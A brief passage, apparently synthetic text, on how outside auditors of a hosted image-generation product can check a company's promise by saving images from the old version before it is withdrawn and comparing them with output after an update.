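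Outsiders can compare a hosted product before and after an update without the company's cooperation. But they can't generate new images with the old version once the company withdraws it, so an auditor who wants to test a promise needs to generate and save the first set of images soon after the company makes the promise.
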